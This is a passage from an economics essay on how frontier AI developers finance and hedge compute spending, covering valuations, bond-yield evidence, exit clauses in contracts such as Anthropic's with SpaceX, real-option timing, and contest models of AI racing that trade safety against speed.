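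OpenAI fits the pattern less well. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 35 times the 2026 revenue it expects, even though its sales are growing more slowly than Anthropic's. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a clearer exception. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without a product, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Some investors will evidently back a believer on reputation alone. But $3 billion is about what Anthropic spends on marketing in six months, so a developer that needs $100 billion will probably have to convince investors who want to see sales.

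### What investors seem to expect

The example assumed that investors give transformative AI a low probability. Anthropic's high share price doesn't settle whether they do, because it is also consistent with a very good business selling ordinary technology. Suppose an investor wants a 10% yearly return on Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation and expects the company to be worth five times its sales in five years, as a mature and profitable software company might be. Sales then have to reach about $480 billion, seven times the third-quarter rate. That would be an extraordinary success, but well short of the trillions of dollars of AI revenue that Amodei expects before 2030, even if three or four companies share that revenue.

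Interest rates might be a better guide, because they depend on the whole economy. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected either enormous growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In the standard textbook formula, the real rate is

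r = ρ + m + γg,

where ρ is impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 10%, it would be 11%. An 8% yearly chance of extinction, with ordinary growth, would give 11% too. A thirty-year bond would yield nearly 10% if investors expected the change to begin in five years.

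Actual yields are nowhere near that. Long-term US government bonds yielded about 4.25% on average in 2023 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). If the argument is right, investors as a group gave little weight to either extreme. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that, across countries, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, which supports part of the argument.

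One objection is that investors who think the market is wrong have little reason to correct it. They could borrow at today's low rates and spend the money before rates rise, but they would have to wait years to be proved right, and a bet on extinction never pays out. A second objection is that the formula uses the growth of investors' own consumption. If they expect AI to make the economy richer while taking their jobs, they should save more, which pushes rates down.

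Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond yields moved around the releases of leading AI models, rather than the level of rates, assuming that nothing else affecting yields tended to happen at the same times. The releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, compared with what they would otherwise have been. Under the textbook formula, this would mean that investors had reduced their yearly probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by three percentage points in total. This is strange because forecasters were predicting at the time that human-level AI would arrive sooner than they had previously thought.

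Björkegren repeated the exercise with a wider set of 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Twenty-four were closed models, which only their developers could run, and 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point for the typical closed model and rose by about as much for the typical open one. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

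Progress in AI does not easily explain the opposite movements, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in the response by model quality, distance behind the best model, or whether forecasters moved their dates. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that they lead more firms to borrow. The timing may also be a coincidence. With 47 windows of 31 trading days in under three years, a typical day falls inside about two of them, so separating the effects of different releases depends on assuming that those effects add up. The rise around open releases is also the less certain of the two findings.

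These studies don't show that investors expect transformative AI soon, but they can't show that investors have ruled it out. A company deciding whether to sell shares can learn more from the price investors offer than from the bond market.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might pay a high price for AI shares even if they think transformative AI is unlikely. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which they buy the shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen notes in the preface that a later result about blocking AI development contains a mistake, but the mistake doesn't affect the pricing argument.

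In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's own consumption falls by 25%. With the level of risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. AI stocks pay out more when this happens, because their share of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%.

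A 1% yearly chance of the leap is enough to make AI shares about twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. The same equations imply that it would lower the safe interest rate by about two percentage points. Low rates and expensive AI shares could come from the same fear, so low rates are weaker evidence that investors doubt transformative AI is near. The possibility of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance, because investors would not be alive to use the dividends.

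If this motive doubled the price investors would pay in the earlier example, from $500 billion to $1 trillion, the gain needed to justify a sale would fall from $210 billion to $80 billion. The company should then sell if the chance of transformative AI arriving within the year was above about 11%, compared with 22% before. Selling shares would cost the company less, even though investors still thought its forecast was probably wrong.

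Nobody has shown that the effect is this large. Chen chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and ordinary optimism about profits could explain the same high prices. The effect also depends on a shortage of AI shares that the public can buy. In the model, most of the extra price would disappear if households could also buy the founders' and early investors' stakes. A developer that lists its shares can sell to investors who want this insurance, but as more developers list, each can charge less for it.

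### What the companies have raised

Anthropic is now a public company. In June, it submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, which it said "gives us the option to go public" (Anthropic, 2026), without committing it to do so. It published the prospectus in October and priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, above its earlier range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began the next day.

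The listing and an accompanying private share sale raised $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). About $2 billion of that went to co-founders who sold some of their own shares, so the company received roughly $117.5 billion before fees.

| Company | Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Up to April 2025 | About $3 billion | $32 billion |
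| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| SpaceX (listing) | June 2026 | About $75 billion | About $1.9 trillion in mid-November |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | A reported $11 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic (listing and private sale) | November 2026 | $119.5 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The figures for OpenAI's March round and Anthropic's May round come from Your AI Reference (2026), an anonymous site. If they are right, OpenAI sold about 14% of itself in March for $122 billion. Anthropic sold about the same share in its May and November deals together, for $183 billion. Raising money in stages helped Anthropic, because its share price had risen by the second sale. Even so, the shares it sold for $65 billion in May were worth roughly $100 billion at the listing price.

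It isn't obvious that Anthropic needed the money so early. Before the listing it still held most of the money it had ever raised, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more cash at the end of June.

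The cash makes more sense as protection against running out of money. If Anthropic's sales stopped growing, the new money would make its cash last until about the middle of 2030 instead of the end of 2028. If sales halved, the cash would last until the spring of 2029, a year longer than without the new money. Anthropic gave up about 8% of the company for this extra time. That is a high price if growth continues, but the extra time could save the company if the revenue is a year late.

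There was also a risk that investors would become less willing to buy. Ortutay reports that several technology companies had recently dropped plans to go public amid fears of an AI bubble and of stricter regulation by the new Congress. A company that waits until it needs money may be unable to raise it at an acceptable price.

Buyers have since paid considerably more than $83. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and at that price the shares Anthropic sold in the listing would have brought in about $15 billion more. They fell by over 10% before trading opened the next morning. On 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within the first minutes of trading (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*). That lower price still values the company at about $2.1 trillion. By this measure Anthropic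 sold its shares cheaply, though the size of the discount varies widely from day to day.

OpenAI has had more trouble getting the price it wants. In September, investors offered to value it at $1.2 trillion when it thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but by December had lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected. It had also delayed its listing to the first half of 2027.

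Accepting the lower valuation would have cost OpenAI fairly little. Raising $30 billion at $1.2 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion means selling 2.4% of the company instead of 2.0%, a difference worth about $7 billion even at OpenAI's own valuation. A company that expected $30 billion to bring transformative AI noticeably closer should have been willing to pay that. But investors may not have been offering the full $30 billion at any acceptable price, which would be a bigger problem than a low valuation for a company with OpenAI's spending plans.

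When SpaceX listed in June, investors didn't have to believe much about AI to buy the shares, because it has rocket and satellite businesses as well as an AI business. It can still use the money they invested for AI, whereas a developer with no other business has to persuade investors about AI itself.

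## Hedges, exit clauses and the value of waiting

A developer without another business to fall back on, such as SpaceX's rockets and satellites, may hedge by selling advertisements, shopping tools or health features, even if it expects transformative AI to make them pointless within a few years. These products matter most if the transformation comes late or never, because the developer will then have to support itself as an ordinary company.

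### Ordinary products as insurance

A hedge makes money on average if its return, multiplied by the chance of needing it, exceeds its cost. In the earlier table of dates and lags, there is a 70% chance that the new revenue takes more than three years, so a product that earns money only in that case has to return at least $1.43 per dollar spent. For an organization that was 90% sure of getting the revenue within three years, the same hedge would have to return at least $10 per dollar.

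This test understates the benefit to a company with large bills, because the money arrives when the company is short of cash. If late revenue left a developer $4 billion short of what it owed its suppliers, an advertising business that earned $4 billion would preserve the rest of the company's value.

Hedges are also cheap compared with compute. A team of 300 engineers at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the team would cost less than 1% of a year's compute at that rate.

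A developer can also hedge through its contracts with existing customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to move business customers, most of whom pay by use, onto non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum payments in exchange for lower prices. Suppose a customer spends $100 million a year, and the developer has already paid for the compute. A 10% discount costs the developer $10 million if the customer would have stayed anyway, but brings in $90 million if the customer would have left. The developer gains on average if the chance of losing the customer without the contract is above 10%.

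The greater harm from hedges, as with products built to impress investors, is that they take staff time from the main effort. Researchers who joined to build transformative AI may also leave if the company starts to reward people mainly for advertising revenue. Suppose the company from the section on raising money, worth either $5 trillion or $200 billion with even odds, could start a consumer business that would add $60 billion to its value in the $200 billion case. The business would add $30 billion on average, but each percentage point off the chance of success would subtract about $47 billion. The hedge would therefore do more harm than good if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.6 of a point. If the insiders were 90% sure of success, the limit would be about 0.13 of a point.

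Nobody can measure effects that small, so the company has to judge by who does the work. A separate team that uses few chips is probably worth having, but a product that takes up the chief scientist's time probably isn't, unless the company puts survival first.

SpaceX shows how a successful hedge can crowd out the main effort. It bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, and rents some of its data centres to other AI companies until its own Grok models need them. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that this business now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Meanwhile, Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine and warned engineers that he could fire them for wasting chips. SpaceX now clearly gives up rent from a competitor on every chip it uses for Grok. The rent will help SpaceX if Grok fails, but the rented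 chips also help Grok's competitors.

### The price of an exit clause

A developer can also pay for the right to leave a contract. Suppose capacity costs $10 billion a year for three years if the order is firm, or $12 billion a year if the developer can cancel after the first. The firm contract costs $30 billion whatever happens. The flexible one costs $12 billion if the developer cancels and $36 billion if it doesn't. If c is the chance of cancelling, the average cost of the flexible contract in billions is

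36 − 24c,

which is below 30 when c is above 25%.

The organization in the opening example would cancel if the technology hadn't arrived within the year. There is a 75% chance of that, so the flexible contract would cost it $18 billion on average. Even a company that was 70% sure of tenfold growth should choose the flexible contract if it would cancel whenever growth fell short.

The risk of bankruptcy makes a flexible contract worth buying even when the chance of cancelling, c, is lower. Suppose that paying $20 billion for useless capacity would bring a one in ten chance of bankruptcy, and that bankruptcy would destroy $240 billion of future business. This adds $24c billion to the average cost of the firm contract, so the flexible contract is better if c is above 12.5%.

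Some exit clauses also let the supplier cancel. If compute becomes scarce, the supplier can do so after the first year and offer the same capacity at double the price. If the chance of this is u, the average cost of the flexible contract rises by 24u, and it is cheaper than the firm contract only if c, the developer's chance of cancelling, is above 25% + u. With u at 20%, c must be above 45%. If the supplier could triple the price, c would have to be above 65%.

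Compute is most likely to be scarce if AI advances quickly, which is what a believer expects. A mutual exit clause therefore protects the believer if its forecast is wrong, but if the forecast is right, the supplier may use the clause and leave the believer with higher costs or without the capacity. A believer should prefer firm contracts for the capacity it will almost certainly need, and pay for exit clauses on the rest.

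### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* reported that either company could end the three-year agreement with 90 days' notice. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that those terms bound Anthropic to pay only about $3.8 billion.

The terms have changed since then. SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, added an initial three-month period in which neither side could give notice. Reuters later reported a total of up to $84.5 billion (龙, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that by October the total had reached $120.5 billion and neither side could give notice until 2027.

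| Terms filed in | Full monthly fee | Headline total | Earliest notice | Most that Anthropic had to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | At once | $3.8 billion |
| June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | After three months | Under $7.5 billion |
| October 2026 | $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | January and March 2027 | Under $19 billion from December |

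(The last two figures in the right-hand column assume that Anthropic gives notice as early as it can and pays the full fee every month until it leaves.)

Anthropic therefore has a 90-day exit but can't use it yet, and leaving now costs about five times as much as it did in May. Even so, Anthropic has to pay only about 15% of the headline total, a small share for a contract of this size.

Musk said he had asked for SpaceX's deal with Anthropic to be short-term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. In June, SpaceX told regulators that the exit clause was inconsistent with substantial dependence on Anthropic, and that it could easily redeploy the capacity. By the third quarter, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic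 is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX could use the clause against Anthropic. In November he predicted that newly elected governors might slow data centre construction, so SpaceX could cancel and offer a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap (IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026)).

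So far, Anthropic seems to be the one giving capacity back. The research firm SemiAnalysis told clients in November that Anthropic would not renew its rental of a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX was offering the cluster to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, 23% below the going rate. At that price, SpaceX would earn about $180 million a month from the cluster, or 6% of what Anthropic will pay it at the full rate. There were also reports that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX altogether after the middle of 2027. Musk said he would gladly take the capacity back but thought the opposite might happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

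Leaving would make financial sense for Anthropic once it has cheaper capacity. The company wrote in its amended filing that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). It doesn't disclose the premium. If the premium is 50%, about $1.7 billion of the $5 billion it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter went toward getting capacity quickly and without a long commitment.

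An exit clause is also worth little to a company that can't move its work elsewhere. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software to distribute its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software also hedges against the risk that Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, which develop AI themselves, will put their own needs first.

### When waiting is worth more than investing

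The organization can also delay signing a contract. In 1986 the economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out how long a company should wait before making an investment it can't reverse, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in a 1994 textbook.

Suppose a project costs I and would be worth V if the company built it today. V moves up and down at random, with volatility σ. Let r be the interest rate, and let δ be the payout, the share of its value that the finished project would earn each year. By waiting, the company gives up the payout but can see how V changes. The right to invest later is worth A × V^b, where A is a constant and b is the positive solution of

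½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

At the best moment to invest, this right is worth exactly V − I, the gain from investing, and the two values rise equally fast as V rises. Those two conditions give the rule: invest when V reaches

I × b/(b − 1).

With an interest rate of 5%, a payout of 5% and a volatility of 40%, b is about 1.44, and the company should wait until the project is worth about 3.3 times its cost. If a project costs $10 billion and is now worth $15 billion, the company gains $5 billion by building it at once, but the right to build it later is worth about $7.4 billion. Waiting is valuable because the company can still invest if V rises and can drop the project if V falls.

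All this assumes the opportunity will still be there. Suppose instead the company has a 50% chance each year of losing it, treated as a constant rate, because a competitor may take the site or transformative AI may arrive first. The final r in the equation then becomes r + 0.5, b rises to about 3.2, and the threshold falls to about 1.5 times the cost. In that case, the company should build the $15 billion project immediately.

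The table shows the threshold, as a multiple of the project's cost, for other assumptions.

| Volatility | No chance of losing the opportunity | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 8.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Short timelines and competition therefore reduce the value of waiting but don't eliminate it. Even with a 50% chance each year of losing a project, it isn't good enough to fund now if it is worth only slightly more than it costs. A believer may also be less sure than a sceptic about what a project will be worth in a few years. If so, the higher volatility makes waiting more valuable, which partly offsets the effect of the shorter timeline.

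The payout matters as much as the date. Chips lose value quickly and have to earn back their cost within a few years, so a 5% payout is far too low for them. At a payout of 30%, with 40% volatility and no chance of losing the opportunity, the threshold is only 1.3. The argument for waiting is strongest for projects that take years to earn anything, such as a chip factory.

The rule also assumes that only companies that wait are hurt when the opportunity disappears. If transformative AI would also make the finished project worthless, as might happen with an ordinary software product, V is lower from the start, and the company should build only if it expects to recover the cost quickly. The rule also treats the chance of losing the opportunity as fixed, but rivals decide when to invest partly by watching each other.

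### Pilots and staged spending

A company can also spend a little now to prepare for a larger decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a business that can adopt AI fully, run a cheap pilot or wait. Tewari works at an investment firm, Omega Venture Partners. The paper is theoretical, so its results come from assumptions about costs and learning, and it does not test how businesses actually decide.

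Suppose full adoption costs $10 million, and today's AI would earn the business $4 million a year. Next year's AI will earn either $8 million or $24 million, with equal probability. A system installed now captures only a quarter of the improvement. A pilot costs $1 million and earns nothing, but makes later adoption 25% more productive. The table gives the average gain over the two years, in millions of dollars.

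| Choice now | Average gain | If next year's AI earns $4 million more in either case |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully | 1 | 2 |
| Wait | 7 | 10 |
| Run a pilot | 9 | 14 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it helps full adoption least because the installed system soon becomes outdated. If that system could receive all the improvements, adopting now would gain $10 million in the original case and be the best choice.

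Customers who expect much better AI next year have a reason to run pilots this year and put off large purchases, so a developer that convinces them of its forecast may lengthen its own revenue lag. The model is less useful for the developer's decisions because it leaves out competitors and limits on borrowing.

Developers can stage their spending by ordering the parts of a data centre that take longest first. Suppose a $10 billion project needs $3 billion now for the building and its power supply, and $7 billion in a year for chips. The finished data centre has a 40% chance of being worth $20 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. Committing the whole sum now loses $2 billion on average. Paying the $3 billion now and ordering the chips in a year only if the outlook is good gains an average of 0.4 × (20 − 7) − 3, or $2.2 billion. In a boom the chips may cost more than $7 billion, but staging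 remains worthwhile until they cost $12.5 billion.

In its new data centres, Anthropic leases the chips, and its partners provide the building and power. According to its prospectus, it secures data-centre capacity early but puts off chip orders until its needs "are more certain". This makes sense because buying chips takes much less time than building a large data centre.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments are less firm than their totals suggest. Of the $895.4 billion it reported in early November, $213.8 billion was in contracts that had termination rights or depended on a condition, and it expected to pay only $4.3 billion under those contracts by the end of September 2027. But many of the conditions concern the suppliers. For example, $34.9 billion of its agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building. If lenders lost confidence in data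 centres, Anthropic might lose capacity it still wanted.

### Capacity that the developer can resell

Resale can partly replace an exit clause. In the three-year example, a developer that signs the firm contract might be able to rent out unneeded capacity at half the contract price. Its average cost would then fall by 10c, where c is the chance of cancelling, and the flexible contract would be cheaper only if c were above 43%. If resale brought in only a fifth of the contract price, the threshold would be 30%.

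How much the developer recovers then depends on prices when it wants to sell. Resale works well if the developer is alone in having spare capacity. SpaceX had capacity that Grok wasn't yet using when Anthropic was desperately short, so it could charge a good price. If demand for AI disappoints everywhere, many developers will have spare capacity at once and few will want to rent it.

The market weakened somewhat in late 2026. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers and raises the question of whether some developers have overcommitted. Its article *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. 钛媒体 reports that SemiAnalysis found SpaceX had cut the hourly rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia design, from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12. EconoTimes' *Musk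 Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Musk's claim that rents are falling only for smaller clusters without fast connections and are rising sharply for large, well-connected ones. Musk rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible because training a frontier model takes many closely connected chips, which are still hard to find.

A frontier developer's largest clusters may therefore hold their value better than a start-up's spare servers. But few companies can afford to rent them, and most of those companies are its competitors. A developer that wants to be first may refuse to sell to them even at a good price.

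### Losses too large to insure

None of these methods could have protected Anthropic if it had made the trillion-dollar order and then fallen short, and Amodei was right to tell Patel that no hedge could.

The loss would be too large for anyone else to bear. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, it would fall $750 billion short of the yearly bill, more than four times the cash that Alphabet's businesses produce in a year before investment. To make that much by betting against AI shares, Anthropic would have to bet against $1.5 trillion of them, and the shares would have to fall by half. That $1.5 trillion equals Anthropic's own total value when it listed.

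Insurance would also cost too much, because it is cheap only for unlikely losses. If there is a 50% chance that growth falls short, a fair premium is half the payout, or $375 billion a year for full cover. The companies best placed to sell such insurance, including cloud providers, chipmakers and the banks that lend to them, would lose heavily in the same slump and might be unable to pay.

An exit clause would only move the loss to the supplier. SpaceX could offer one because it had other businesses and might be able to use the chips itself. A supplier that has to borrow to build a data centre usually needs a firm contract to show its lenders. Few suppliers could afford to hold a trillion dollars' worth of empty buildings if their only tenant left.

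Money can't make up for some losses. A payment is useless after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and does little for an organization that aimed to be first or to make the transition safe. To limit the financial risk, Amodei relied on a smaller order.

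## When a rival's spending changes the answer

A smaller order protects a company from bankruptcy, but it may give the lead to a rival that orders more. The earlier calculations treated the company's chance of winning as fixed, but in a competition it depends on what its rivals spend.

### Spending to win

In a standard economic model of contests, due to Gordon Tullock, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a company values winning at V, spends x and faces a rival that spends y, its expected profit is

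V × x/(x + y) − x.

If a company spends x and its rival spends y, another dollar raises the company's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². For a prize worth V, the company should stop spending when V × y/(x + y)² falls to 1. Two companies that value the prize equally then spend V/4 each, or 25 each for a prize worth 100. If one values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, they spend about 22 and 11, and the company that values it more has a two-thirds chance of winning.

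Each rival spends in proportion to how much it values winning, whatever the source of that value. A believer that sees a 10% chance of a $1 trillion prize should spend as much as a sceptic that is sure the prize is an ordinary business worth $100 billion.

The best reply to a rival that spends y is √(Vy) − y. For a prize worth 100, this gives:

| Rival spends | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 21 |
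| 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 21 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 100 or more | 0 |

When a rival spends more, a company should raise its own spending only while the rival's total is below a quarter of what winning is worth to the company. Past that point the company should cut back, and it should give up once the rival's spending equals the full value of the prize. Patel thought that a competitor's trillion-dollar order would justify a bigger order from Anthropic. If the competitor raises its order from $300 billion to $1 trillion, a company that values winning at $10 trillion should raise its own spending from about $1.4 trillion to $2.2 trillion, but one that values winning at $2 trillion should cut its spending from about $475 billion to $414 billion.

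All this assumes that the loser gets nothing. If the winner's business is worth 100 and the loser's 60, the companies are competing only for the difference of 40, and each should spend 10 instead of 25. Amodei expects three or four frontier developers to last, which is a reason to spend less on finishing first.

### Why rivals sometimes wait

Rivals also affect how long a company should wait before investing. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), Helen Weeds modeled two firms that each choose when to start researching the same invention. Only one can win the patent, and its value changes at random. For some parameter values, fear that the rival will move first makes one firm invest early, and the other follows later. For others, both firms wait longer than a firm without rivals would, because whoever starts will set off a race.

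Suppose it costs 40 to enter a market that is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing, and companies will learn which next year. If two companies enter now, each has an even chance of winning the market and expects 50 − 40, or 10. If both wait, they enter only in the good case, and each expects 0.5 × (100 − 40), or 30. If only one enters now, its year's head start wins it the market, and it expects 100 − 40, or 60.

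If the rival would notice and follow at once, a company that enters early gets only 10, so both wait. If the rival needs a year to respond, each company wants to go first, so both enter and each ends up with 10. Data centres take a year or two to secure, so AI developers have more reason to pre-empt one another than companies that can respond to each other within weeks.

### Trading safety for speed

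In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which haste can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

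Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, and let e be the share of the value that a team loses if its rival builds safe AI first. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. That is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will overtake if s is above Δ/e, so when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

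s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70% if losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), but 40% if losing costs half the value. With no lead, both teams abandon precautions.

A leader in this model should therefore slow down until its lead is only as large as it needs to stay in front. In practice, it may have little lead to spare. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

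A follower that can't win safely may prefer to gamble. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning if it is careful. A shortcut carries a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys everything, but raises the chance of winning to 30% if there is no disaster. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, being careful has an expected value of 10 and the shortcut 24 (0.8 × 30). But if the loser keeps a business worth 60, being careful has an expected value of 64 and the shortcut about 58. A follower with a lasting business is therefore less dangerous than one in a winner-takes-all race, because it has more to lose in a disaster.

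People seem to behave in much the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe over safe development in a repeated game where they didn't know which round would be the last. Players in an experiment risk far less than a company does, so this is only weak evidence about AI developers.

### When rivals can see each other stop

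In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses only once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two identical firms decide at every moment whether to keep improving their technology. A firm's technology improves at a steady rate until the firm stops, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the risk of this depends only on the more advanced firm's technology.

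A firm that expects its rival to stop should continue as long as the yearly growth in its profits from further progress would exceed the yearly risk of disaster. Competition makes continuing more attractive, because a firm that advances also takes customers from its rival.

In one of their examples, progress increases the available prize at a rate of 30% a year, and the risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. If the firms always split the customers evenly, their formulas imply that both stop after about one year, with a total risk of 22%. If customers favour the better technology, the last firm stops after 1.9 to 3.5 years, and the total risk is 44% to 78%.

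The race does end, because each firm can see the other stop. At the upper limit, each firm wants to stop once its rival has, so either can safely stop first.

In practice, news of a stop takes time to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a much more dangerous technology, for which the yearly rate of disaster is 100% (a 63% chance within a year). Progress raises a firm's profits at 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. With a discount rate of 10%, the firm's value in years of current profit is:

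| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Firm never stops | 1.67 | 1.18 |

Each firm's best choice is to race if its rival races and stop if its rival stops. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma that people often have in mind when they discuss AI races, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does.

If each firm is sure the other is rational, slow news causes trouble in this example only when it takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the news takes two years on average, and each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9%, both firms always race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as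 trust grows.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can even keep both firms from stopping. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, they can stop together when news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

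Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Monitoring whether a rival has stopped is therefore more useful than publishing how close it is to winning.

The thresholds for trust are low because the example is so dangerous and because stopping removes all the danger. If the existing danger remained after both firms stopped, their only reason to stop would be to keep it from growing. A firm already facing a high but steady risk might continue because it had little left to lose.

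### How much speed the contest adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors to the earlier model of a laboratory's last 18 months before AI outperforms top experts. Three laboratories each choose a constant share of compute for capability research and keep 5% for safety. Each laboratory adds to the total danger, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three. They also compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, and gives it a 55% chance of winning against two rivals that are level with each other.

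Gan asks how much danger a month's delay has to remove before a laboratory will accept it. If a common rule delays everyone, the industry loses only the month's discounting, so a cut of 0.25% in total danger is enough. A laboratory acting alone bears only a third of the danger it creates, so it requires 0.75%. It also loses part of its chance at the prize. The full requirement is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

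where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories this comes to 0.75% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

| Case | Compute for research | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
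| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three, a head start matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, a head start doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
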